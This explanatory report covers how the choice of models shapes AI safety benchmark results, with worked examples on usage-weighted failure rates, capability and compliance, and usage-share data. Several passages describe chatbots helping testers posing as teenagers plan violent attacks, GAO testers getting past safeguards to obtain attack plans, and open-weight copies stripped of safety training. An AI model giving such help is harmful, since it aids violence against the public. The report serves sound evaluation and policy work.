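# Choosing Which AI Models to Test When Safety Benchmarks Inform Policy

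## What a safety benchmark measures and who acts on the result

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks, with a scoring rule, that measures how often an artificial intelligence model behaves harmfully. These benchmarks usually test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies cite the results when they release a model, governments use them to judge risk, and newspapers turn them into headlines about what "AI" will help people do. The results cover only the models that testers choose. There are many models, most companies offer several versions, and outsiders can download and alter some of them. Two careful teams using the same prompts can therefore publish very different numbers if they choose different models.

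### From a prompt to a failure rate

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares benchmarking to an exam in class. Every model gets the same questions, which stay the same over time, and a grader marks the answers against criteria set in advance. In a safety exam, the right answer is often a refusal. The tester sends the model a harmful request, such as a request for help with fraud, and records the response. A judge then decides whether the response was unsafe. Because there may be thousands of responses, the judge is often a second language model working from written instructions, known as a rubric. The failure rate is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe response, meaning that the model complied. It equals one minus the refusal rate.

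The judge has a surprisingly large effect on that number. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five popular benchmarks and scored the responses to each one's prompts by the rules of all the others. They collected each model's responses once and reused them, so the behaviour being judged was the same every time. The table gives the results for the prompts from one of the benchmarks, ForbiddenQuestions.

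| Benchmark that supplied the scoring rule | What the judge counts as unsafe | Share of responses judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any real attempt at an answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | A response that raises ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A score of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | about 29% |
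| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only "97% unsafe" or "12% unsafe" cannot tell what was measured. Across all the prompt sets, changing the judge moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, though this held for only 8 of the 13 models in the study, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

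The choice of models also affected that table. Three of the 13 models were copies whose safety training others had removed, and they presumably raise the figures in every row. Leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions judge, which failed nearly everything, the researchers found that two of these three copies stayed among the four least safe models whichever prompts and judge they used. Google's Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest. The order in the middle varied far more, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine places. A tester who fills a sample with models from one end of the range can therefore predict roughly how it will compare with other samples before sending any prompts.

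A failure rate also gives little information about how severe the failures are. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% used pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. The rest would count a recipe for a stink bomb and a recipe for a nerve agent as one failure each. The rate also doesn't reflect how often real people make the kinds of requests being tested. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused about 98% of test requests about self-harm and about 85% of those for sexual content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content was more than a hundred times as common as self-harm.

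### What a benchmark leaves to other tests

CSET divides safety tests into two kinds. Model safety evaluations examine only a model's outputs, to see whether it can supply a given piece of information, how accurate it is, and what it will not provide. Contextual safety evaluations examine what happens when people use the model, including whether an attacker can get around its restrictions and whether access to it makes an attack easier to plan. Benchmarks are model safety evaluations. The standard contextual method is the uplift study, in which researchers compare how well some participants do a task with an AI model and how well others do it without one.

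There can be a wide gap between what a benchmark measures and the real-world danger. For example, a benchmark can show whether a chatbot gives accurate answers about dangerous organisms, but not whether those answers would save time for a novice trying to make a biological weapon, or whether a search engine would work just as well. CSET cites an uplift study of biological attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely than access to a language model to affect the quality of their plans. All such tests measure stand-ins for the real danger, because nobody runs an actual attack as a test. Benchmarks are a less direct measure than uplift studies, but they are cheap and repeatable, and they allow comparison across many models. These are good reasons to use benchmarks, and they are also why the choice of models matters so much.

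### Models, products and versions

A model is a trained network, while a product is the app or website people use, with its own hidden instructions, filters, search tools and choice of model. "Gemini" is the name of both a product and a family of models, and Google can replace the model inside the product without changing the name on the screen. Companies also offer their models in tiers, such as free and paid, or small and flagship, so a free user may be talking to a different model from the one the company announced.

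Most researchers send their prompts through an API, the interface that developers use to build a model into their own software, rather than through the app. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) checked whether this matters. They put 401 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in, through both the website and the API. On one of the benchmarks, SafetyBench, the API gave the correct answer 88.5% of the time and the website 85.9% with web search off. With search on, the website did better, scoring 84.4% to the API's 80.6%. These gaps are small, but they show that app and API results can differ even when the model is nominally the same. Because answering multiple-choice questions correctly is different from refusing to help with a crime, the experiment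 does not show how much the failure rates on harmful requests would differ.

The other big division is between closed and open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that the developer can therefore update, restrict or withdraw the model, and see who is using it and for what. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation. Some people remove the safety training and distribute the modified model, which may have nearly the same name as the original but refuse almost nothing. Test results for the original are then a poor guide to how the modified model behaves.

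### What a model can do and what it agrees to do

Capability is what a model can do, and permissiveness is what it will do when asked. Suppose a newspaper puts a chatbot on its puzzle page and instructs it never to give away the crossword answers. One model is capable but strict, so it could solve the whole grid but declines. Another is permissive but incapable, so it fills the squares with nonsense. If the judge counts any attempt at an answer as a failure, the second model fails every time. If the judge counts only correct answers as failures, the second model passes because it is bad at crosswords.

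Real benchmarks have the same problem. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 may rate as less safe than GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, simply because GPT-2 can't produce a weapon design. A low failure rate can come from good safeguards or from a lack of capability, and only the safeguards will remain in the next, more capable version.

Developers test a model twice, once before its guardrails are added and once with them in place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, an industry document, calls the first a "maximal capability" evaluation, in which testers use every tool they have to find the most the model can do. It calls the second a "safeguard" evaluation. Hadley, whose article reports on a benchmark for terrorist misuse, writes that capability limits how much help a model could give, while guardrails and disposition determine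 how much it will give.

### Who acts on the numbers

Developers cite benchmark scores in the documents they publish with new models. According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, independent auditors use the scores to advise on whether a model is ready for release, and the scores are increasingly used in risk assessments associated with the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency, NIST. Government testing bodies, often called AI safety institutes, also run evaluations. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, issued draft guidelines for automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026, as Encarnación and colleagues note.

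Governments could also use benchmark results when deciding which companies to buy from. In May 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Trump administration to withhold government contracts from companies whose models fail security screening, according to the OECD's *Advocacy Group Urges US to Screen AI Models for Security Risks* (2026). Under such a rule, a great deal of money could depend on which version of a model is screened.

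Legislators get test results from their own auditors as well as from campaigners. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates on behalf of Congress, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In each case the safeguards reacted, the testers got past them with common techniques, and the platform produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the plans would work. This contextual evaluation did not produce a failure rate, but GAO still had to choose which platforms to test, and it describes the four as among the most used.

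Benchmarks may not serve all these readers well, and some of the people who build them share that doubt. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a small interview study with five benchmark developers, found a tension between how useful the developers meant evaluations of deployed systems to be and how useful they thought those evaluations were. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about work at the think tank RAND, Wei argues that policymakers learn little from a bare number until someone ties it to a concrete account of the risk and to something a government can do. Wei adds that because policymakers need a view of the whole field, RAND tests many models, whereas a typical machine-learning paper compares a few.

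### Eight out of ten

In December 2025, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks. Eight helped in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

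Others soon repeated the finding. *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* (Kaun, 2026) used "8 out of 10" in a call for European action. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union site on children's online safety, reported it as "80% of chatbots" but also said the test covered ten.

The figure is correct for those ten products, but a figure for chatbots in general would depend on the list. The result would have been 100% if the researchers had tested only ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Meta AI, and 40% if they had added ten more chatbots that behaved like Claude. The figure also counts each chatbot equally, however many teenagers use it and however often it helped. ChatGPT, which helped in 61% of cases according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, counts the same as Perplexity, which helped in 100%.

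Google told reporters that the researchers had tested "an older model that no longer powers Gemini", according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). This is a weak defence of the answers Gemini gave users in December, but it means the study's figure may not describe Gemini today. OpenAI called the method "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model.

Mitchell (2026) reported on tests by the nonprofit Aithos under a headline of the same form, *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says*. A hurried reader could take it to mean that there are exactly 12 leading models.

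### Three ways to choose, and a fourth

A selection rule is the rule by which models enter a test. Three of them have a clear rationale:

- **By use:** test the models and products that people in a given population actually use, in the versions they get.
- **By capability:** test the most capable models, because they mark the limit of the help that anyone could obtain.
- **By permissiveness:** test the models that refuse least, modified open-weight copies included, because a determined attacker can go looking for them.

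The fourth rule is convenience, and testers seldom state it. They run the models that are cheap, familiar or easy to reach, such as those with an API. A chatbot available only in a messaging app takes much more work to test, so it can be left out of a study without anyone having decided to exclude it.

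## Three policy questions and the sample each one needs

A health ministry may want to know how much harmful material chatbots give people in its own country. An agency planning for the next few years would want to know what AI could soon make possible. A police force needs to know what a determined criminal can get today. All three could use the same prompts and judge, but they should send the prompts to different models.

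To calculate the difference, suppose the world has five models and two countries. Model A is a company's flagship, C is a cheap model that comes free with a messaging app popular in country 2, and E is a modified open-weight model. Capability scores run from 0 to 1, with the best model at 1.

| Model | Failure rate | Capability | Share of use, country 1 | Share of use, country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
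| A | 5% | 1.0 | 70% | 40% |
| B | 8% | 0.8 | 15% | 10% |
| C | 25% | 0.7 | 10% | 45% |
| D | 40% | 0.6 | 4% | 4% |
| E | 95% | 0.5 | 1% | 1% |

The unweighted average of the five failure rates is 34.6%. This figure applies to someone who picks one of the five models at random for every request, which few people do.

### How much harm do people here meet?

The ministry needs a usage-weighted rate, which counts each model in proportion to its share of use:

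usage-weighted rate = sum over all models of (share of use × failure rate)

In country 1 the five products are 3.5, 1.2, 2.5, 1.6 and 0.95 percentage points, which add up to 9.75%. In country 2 they are 2.0, 0.8, 11.25, 1.6 and 0.95, which add up to 16.6%. The models are identical in both countries, but the rate is higher in country 2 because so many people there use C, which produces about two thirds of the failures there.

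If a regulator sets a pass mark of 10%, C, D and E fail, and a newspaper in either country could truthfully report that three in five AI models failed a safety test. The failing models account for 15% of use in country 1 and 50% in country 2. A regulator in country 1 might reasonably leave the market alone and worry about a few fringe products, while a regulator in country 2 should probably contact the maker of C.

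The calculation assumes that harmful requests are spread across models the same way as ordinary ones. But people who want something harmful have a reason to look for a model that will supply it, so E could have 1% of all use and 10% of the harmful requests. If the other models keep their relative shares of the rest, country 1's rate rises from 9.75% to 17.5%, which is higher than country 2's original figure. The ideal weight is therefore a model's share of harmful requests, but testers rarely have that figure and use the model's share of visits or users instead.

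### Why the version matters more than the number of brands

Five models sounds like a decent sample, but a weighted average may depend on only one or two of them. The effective number of models gives a rough measure of this:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

The effective number ranges from one, when a single model has the whole market, to five, when all five models have equal shares. It is 1.9 in country 1 and 2.7 in country 2. If the models' failure rates have independent measurement errors of the same size, country 1's usage-weighted rate is about as uncertain as a plain average of two models' rates.

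Testing more brands does little about this. Five new chatbots with a combined 1% of use would raise country 1's rate by less than one point, even if they complied with every harmful request. Testing the wrong version of A could cause a much larger error. Suppose the tester used A's paid tier, which fails 5% of the time, while the public uses a free tier that fails 15% of the time. Country 1's true rate is then 16.75%, not 9.75%, and part of the apparent gap between the countries came from which tier was tested.

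Real versions do differ by this much. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. On requests to depict violence, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.69 and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.35. Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored 1.00, so testers can't assume that a smaller model refuses less. Releases of a single model can also differ. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) tested four releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the risks named in OpenAI's usage policies. The older releases refused more than 60% of the requests, and the newest refused less than 40%.

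A tester with a small budget should therefore spend much of it testing the tiers and versions of the leading product that people actually get, before adding a fifteenth brand. It can be hard to find out which versions those are.

### What people ask for

Usage shares correct for which models people use, but not for what they ask. A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts about self-harm and sexual content treats the two as equally common. Yu and colleagues, in their review of 210 benchmarks, propose a correction:

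calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The result estimates the share of queries in which a user asks for a given kind of harmful content and gets it. Yu and colleagues also advise benchmark makers to call a raw failure rate an "observed frequency" rather than a probability, because it describes one fixed set of prompts.

They apply the formula to Claude 3 Haiku. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024*, which has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from *WildChat* (2024), which has more than a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. The main table mistakenly swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content, along with the results, so its last two results do not follow from the formula. Haiku's refusal rates in an appendix are about 81% for sexual content and 85% for violence. The table below gives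 the results per million queries.

| Category | Prevalence in WildChat | Result as printed | Formula with the main table's refusal rates | Formula with the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,000 | 11,500 |

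The swap matters to anyone who reads only the main table, because it makes violence look like the most common failure when sexual content failures are about ten times as common as violence failures. It doesn't change the general argument. Haiku failed about nine times as often on sexual content as on self-harm, and accounting for prevalence raises that ratio to about a thousand.

The prevalence figures are the weak part of this calculation. *WildChat* collected conversations by offering free, anonymous access to a chatbot on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and people shared the link on Reddit. The paper warns that its users probably lean towards the IT community and that anonymity may attract people with toxic requests. It also reports prevalences for ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish, of 0.08% for sexual content and 0.06% for violence. With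 those figures, Haiku's failures per million queries fall to about 155 for sexual content and 91 for violence, and the gap between the two shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and say that they are not seeking precise estimates. Prevalence clearly belongs in the calculation, but a ministry that borrows either set of figures is assuming that its citizens ask for the same things as anonymous WildChat users or people who post their chats online.

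### What could AI soon make possible?

The planning agency wants to know the limit of what AI can do, so in the example it only needs to test A. Including B, C, D and E in an average would lower the capability score from 1.0 to 0.72 and understate that limit. Market share is also irrelevant, since A would still be the model to test if it were new and had no users.

The UK government's AI Security Institute samples this way. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws trend lines through only the best model so far in each area, such as cyber tasks or work without supervision.

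A's failure rate of 5% is little comfort here because it depends on today's guardrails, and the agency is asking about a capability that other developers may soon reproduce without them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that AISI put the lag between leading open models and closed ones at four to seven months in cyber capabilities. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. In the example, if a modified model like E reached A's present capability and still complied 95% of the time, a wrongdoer could get roughly twice as much from it as from E today.

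### What can a determined wrongdoer get today?

The police force cares about both capability and compliance, and a simple score multiplies the two:

usable help = capability × failure rate

The scores are 0.05 for A, 0.064 for B, 0.175 for C, 0.24 for D and 0.475 for E. A wrongdoer who can choose freely will take E and needs only one copy, so the relevant figure is the highest score, not the average. The highest score is the same in both countries. E barely affects a usage-weighted rate because it accounts for only 1% of use.

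The criminal's best choice of model also depends on the task. If a crime needs a capability above 0.55, E is not capable enough, however permissive it is, and the best choice is D, at 0.24. If the crime needs 0.75, only A and B are capable enough, and B is slightly better for the criminal. A tester who tries only the most permissive model would miss this.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, addresses the problem by identifying a set of models. Its monitor covers models from 15 developers, and *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on this frontier if no other model scores both higher on capability and lower on safety. All five invented models would be on it, because compliance rises with each step down in capability. Real models fit this pattern less neatly. Concordia found that reasoning models, which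 work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than others but about equally safe.

The monitor also tracks the highest risk index any model has reached. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, this maximum rose by 31% for cyber offence and 50% for loss of control, while the indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low. By August 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China was reporting severalfold rises in an updated version of the monitor. The running maximum is useful to the police force but would badly mislead the ministry, because it can never fall and a model that hardly anyone uses can raise it.

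Multiplying capability by compliance only approximates how dangerous a model is. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) calculates "effective dangerous capabilities" this way, but it measures capability with harmless questions because publishing a test containing weapon instructions would be unwise. If a model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones on similar subjects, the score overstates the danger.

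Persistence can change the ranking. A's failure rate of 5% could mean that it always answers one prompt in twenty and always refuses the other nineteen, in which case asking again achieves nothing. It could also mean that A answers any prompt about one time in twenty, in which case somebody who asks twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. If all five models behave in the second way, their scores after twenty attempts are 0.70 for C, 0.65 for B, 0.64 for A, 0.60 for D and 0.50 for E. E, previously the wrongdoer's best choice, is now the worst. Recording one response per prompt is not enough to distinguish the two cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that repeated sampling gets unsafe outputs even from models that appear safe, and calls a single estimate for each query a poor proxy for behaviour in deployment. The company that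 runs A can notice a customer who asks for the same poison twenty times and close the account, but nobody monitors a person who runs E at home.

Which models count as "accessible" may depend on the actor. Anyone can download open weights, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the added risk at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The best model a lone fraudster can use may therefore differ from the best one a state-backed hacking group can use. The framework, which Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, still recommends that developers set more cautious capability triggers for open-weight models than for closed ones, because most controls on deployment disappear once the weights are public.

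### From compliance to damage

None of these scores says how much damage follows. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* argues that limits on risk itself are more principled than limits on capability, though harder to evaluate. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to build such a limit for cyberattacks. For each type of attack they calculate:

expected harm = number of attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

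They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and add up the differences across ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, for example, they assume that there would be 50,000 attempts a year without AI and that a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview adds 10% more. If 60% of the extra 5,000 attempts succeed and each successful attack costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten tries.

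The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion if the public can access the model through an API. For other forms of access, Anterola and colleagues multiply by an exposure scalar, which compares the harm under each release condition with the harm under public API access. Where the table gives a range, the scalar depends on the attacker's skill.

| Who can reach the model, and how | Exposure scalar | Added harm per year |
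|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | 2.0 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public API | 1.0 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Quoting these dollar figures as findings would be a mistake. Anterola and colleagues describe the scalars as their own uncited assumptions, and no measurement supports the idea that open weights double the harm. The starting point, $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The model also leaves out AI's help to defenders. The 60% chance of success is doubtful too, since multiplying the assumed success rates for each stage of the attack gives about 8%.

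The structure is more useful than the totals because it separates what a model can do from who can access it. About 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill, high-volume crime such as phishing and email fraud. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm, so most of the modelled harm doesn't require a frontier model. If the assumptions are even roughly right, someone estimating total cybercrime should test the cheap, widely available models as well as the most capable one. This conclusion is shaky, though, because Anterola and colleagues chose the split between types of attack to fit the $500 billion total and call the dominance of low-skill crime a modelling choice.

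### Where usage shares mislead

Even for the ministry, a usage-weighted rate is imperfect because it treats each unit of use as equally risky. A night-long session with a chatbot may count as one visit, the same as looking up a recipe. Conversation lengths vary widely. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of publicly shared chats, the median conversation was two turns for ChatGPT and Claude and one for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, but some conversations on the last three ran to hundreds of turns.

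Answers also vary in how harmful they are. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared the severity of prompts with the severity of the responses and found that 61% of responses were less harmful than the prompt, 36% were equally harmful and 3% were more harmful. Some harmless prompts drew harmful detail that nobody had requested, so compliance with harmful requests was only part of the problem.

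Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health combines several of these factors. In conversations about suicide attempts resulting in injury, the models behind ChatGPT and Claude both fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time, so an ordinary benchmark would score them equally. But Yu and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT reached 59% of US teenagers who seek mental health advice from AI and Claude 3%, and that ChatGPT's burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large. Because ChatGPT had about 20 times as many of these conversations, Claude's potential harm per conversation was higher, despite the identical failure rate. These are rough estimates of exposure, not counts of injured teenagers. The reach figures are proxies that need not add up to 100%, and the 10% printed for Gemini does not fit its estimated 14,000 conversations a month, which would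 imply about 18%.

Who uses a chatbot can matter as much as how many people use it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another language model rate its safety on a seven-point scale. With no information about the user, the judge model rated the answers about 5 on average, or "safe". When it was told that the user was, say, poor, isolated and chronically ill, its ratings of the same answers dropped to 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Including some of these details in the user's prompt did not close the gap. Kempermann and colleagues did not formally check the judge against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but ratings fell for all three models. A chatbot with 4% of a national market could therefore deserve far more attention than its share suggests if most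 of its users are in debt or in crisis.

Rare disasters are the hardest case for any average. Suppose people in country 1 send a million harmful requests. At a failure rate of 9.75%, they get 97,500 harmful answers, of which 9,500 come from E. If one of those 9,500 helps cause a disaster as bad as 100,000 ordinary failures, it does more harm than all the other harmful answers combined. A severe case can also dominate a financial estimate. Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly copyright liability of a platform with 1,000 daily users by multiplying a failure rate of 0.6% by the prevalence of such requests, the chance of a lawsuit, the number of queries and the average damages. The result is on the order of $10,000. Replacing average damages of about $32,000 with a severe case of $2.9 million increases the estimate about ninetyfold, even though the model behaves the same way.

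## Which models people use and which versions they get

To calculate a usage-weighted failure rate, a tester needs failure rates and usage shares. Failure rates are fairly easy to measure, but usage shares are much harder because the companies that know how many people use a chatbot in Kenya or Brazil rarely publish the numbers. Outsiders have to estimate usage from the links people click, the websites they visit, the data their computers send to Microsoft and their survey answers. These estimates can differ by a factor of several hundred. Even when the estimates for a brand match, they don't show which version of a model people used.

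### Clicks, visits and surveys

Statcounter, a web analytics company, has its code on more than a million websites. When someone clicks a link to one of them in a chatbot's answer, the browser usually passes on where the click came from, and Statcounter counts a referral. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) gives ChatGPT 76.85% of referrals in April 2026, Gemini 9%, Perplexity 7.73%, Microsoft Copilot 3.76% and Claude 2.66%. These figures leave out any use that doesn't lead to a click, such as getting help with an essay. Perplexity, which works much like a search engine, does well on this measure. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is missing because it doesn't pass on the referral information.

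Referral shares can badly understate how much people use a chatbot, as they seem to for DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot. Its share fell from 2.7% in August 2025 to 0.18% in September and 0.01% in October, and has barely moved since. Statcounter gives no reason. DeepSeek probably didn't lose more than 99% of its users in two months, because its own website still gets substantial traffic. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*, the analytics company Similarweb estimated that DeepSeek had 3.2% of global AI web traffic in February 2026, about 320 times its share of referrals that month. DeepSeek most likely began withholding referral information, as Grok does.

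Visits are a better guide to use than referrals, but they change quickly. Similarweb put Claude's share of visits at 3.3% in February. By October, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), Claude had 11.7% of visits to the seven largest chatbots, behind ChatGPT with 56.6% and Gemini with 24.7%. A tester who left Claude out in February because few people used it would have had to reconsider by October. Website visits also miss much of the use of phone apps. Fortune (2026) reported data from another company, Apptopia, that put Grok's share of the app market at 15.2% in January, several times its share of web traffic in February.

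*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), a World Bank study, compares countries using website traffic to the 60 most visited generative AI tools. The traffic data come from Semrush, which makes estimates from panels of web users, tracking codes and server logs. ChatGPT had 77% of the traffic in April 2025. About 24% of internet users in high-income countries used it, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income, 4.7% in lower-middle-income and 0.7% in low-income countries. The data leave out AI features inside general websites such as Bing, requests through an API, and open-weight models that companies run privately. Coverage is thin where people search with Baidu or Yandex instead of Google, and people who use a VPN can appear to be in another country.

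Researchers can ask users about all of this directly, if their survey reaches the right people. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them and Gemini for 25%. The table shows these answers alongside the traffic figures.

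| What the source counts | Place and date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks from chatbots to websites (Statcounter) | World, February 2026 | 80.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% | invisible | 0.01% |
| Visits to chatbot websites (Similarweb) | World, February 2026 | 61.7% | 24.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| App market share (Apptopia) | January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | not given | 15.2% | not given |
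| Main assistant (Zou) | United States, June 2026 | 58.2% | 25.4% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

ChatGPT and Gemini have a combined share of 70% to 88% in every row, so a tester who wants a usage-weighted rate should start with those two, whichever source is right. The smaller shares are much less certain.

Zou's survey also shows how an error in the analysis can shift the result. Pollsters usually weight their answers, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches a known population. Everyone in this sample used AI, and AI users are younger and better educated than non-users, so the sample should be weighted to match AI users rather than all adults. Weighting it to match all adults gives extra influence to its older members, who lean towards Gemini. ChatGPT's share then drops from 58% to 52% and Gemini's rises from 25% to 31%. The 6-point drop in ChatGPT's share is larger than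 its margin of sampling error, which is 2.3 points either way. The weighting error could be larger in a country where only one adult in ten uses AI, because the users there probably differ even more from everyone else.

A chatbot's share of users also depends on how a survey defines use. Only 0.6% of Zou's respondents called Meta AI their main assistant, but 20.5% had used it in the past month. Shares vary by task as well. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for 33% of those who used AI for coding, compared with 39% for ChatGPT. A test of whether chatbots will write malicious software should therefore give Claude far more weight than its overall share suggests.

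### How Microsoft estimates AI use in a whole country

Microsoft publishes the most detailed country figures. They begin with Windows computers, as Misra, Wang and colleagues explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. Unless users opt out, Windows sends Microsoft diagnostic data that show visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Microsoft drops people who use the computer for less than 90 minutes a month, then calculates:

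AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × mobile scaling factor

The mobile factor comes from Statcounter's figures on how much of a country's web traffic is on phones. If 30% of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and 15% of its working-age people have a computer, the desktop estimate is 4.5%. If phones also carry twice as much web traffic as computers, Microsoft assumes that mobile AI use is twice as high too, at 9%. It adds the two estimates and subtracts a small amount for people who use both, which gives 13.1%. If the true ratio for AI were four to one, the total would be 21.7%. In countries where most people go online by phone, most of the estimate therefore depends on an assumption that Misra and colleagues call difficult to validate.

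Microsoft also adjusts the figures where its data are sparse or would give odd results. It sets each country's device figure to at least 10%, even if the country has very few computers, because the results would otherwise look unrealistically low. Where fewer users than average share their data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft mixes in the global average. A country with half the usual rate of sharing gets an estimate based half on its own data and half on the global average. Misra and colleagues also pool countries with little data or small populations, so Ethiopia, Uganda, Tanzania, Sudan and four others share one East African estimate.

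Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that 8.7% of working-age Nigerians used AI in the first half of 2025 and 9.3% in the second. It gives exactly the same two figures for eleven other countries, including Ghana, Mali and Togo, probably because the countries' data were pooled. Nigeria has Africa's largest population, but its figures appear to be West African averages.

The estimates are still useful for broad trends. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put AI use at 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. For the second quarter, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported 28.8% and 16.2% in *微软报告* (2026). The gap had by then widened to 12.6 percentage points, from 9.8 in early 2025. But these figures count people who use any AI tool, and a benchmark designer needs to know which tools people use.

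### Two pictures of Africa

In Statcounter's data, Africa looks much like the rest of the world. Voronoi (2026), a data visualisation site, gives the shares for February 2026 as 79.2% for ChatGPT, 8.83% for Gemini, 5.79% for Copilot, 4.99% for Perplexity, 1.18% for Claude and 0.01% for DeepSeek. A tester who chose models based on these shares would leave out DeepSeek.

Microsoft's report on late 2025 gives the opposite advice. It estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions, and attributes this to a free chatbot that needs no credit card and to promotion by partners such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The report gives DeepSeek's exact share for only four countries: 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It shows shares for African countries only as shaded bands on a map.

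Reports on Microsoft's data gave different figures for DeepSeek's share in African countries. The Financial Times article *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle, 2026) gave 18% for Ethiopia and 17% for Zimbabwe. AP's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gave 11–14% for Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. The consultancy Global Advisors (2026) gave 11–14% for Uganda and Niger only, and 16–20% for Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Malawi, Tunisia and Madagascar. The Financial Times also listed Ethiopia and Zimbabwe among the ten economies where DeepSeek's share is highest, so the higher figures probably reflect Microsoft's data correctly. Even 11% is more than a thousand times Statcounter's figure for the continent.

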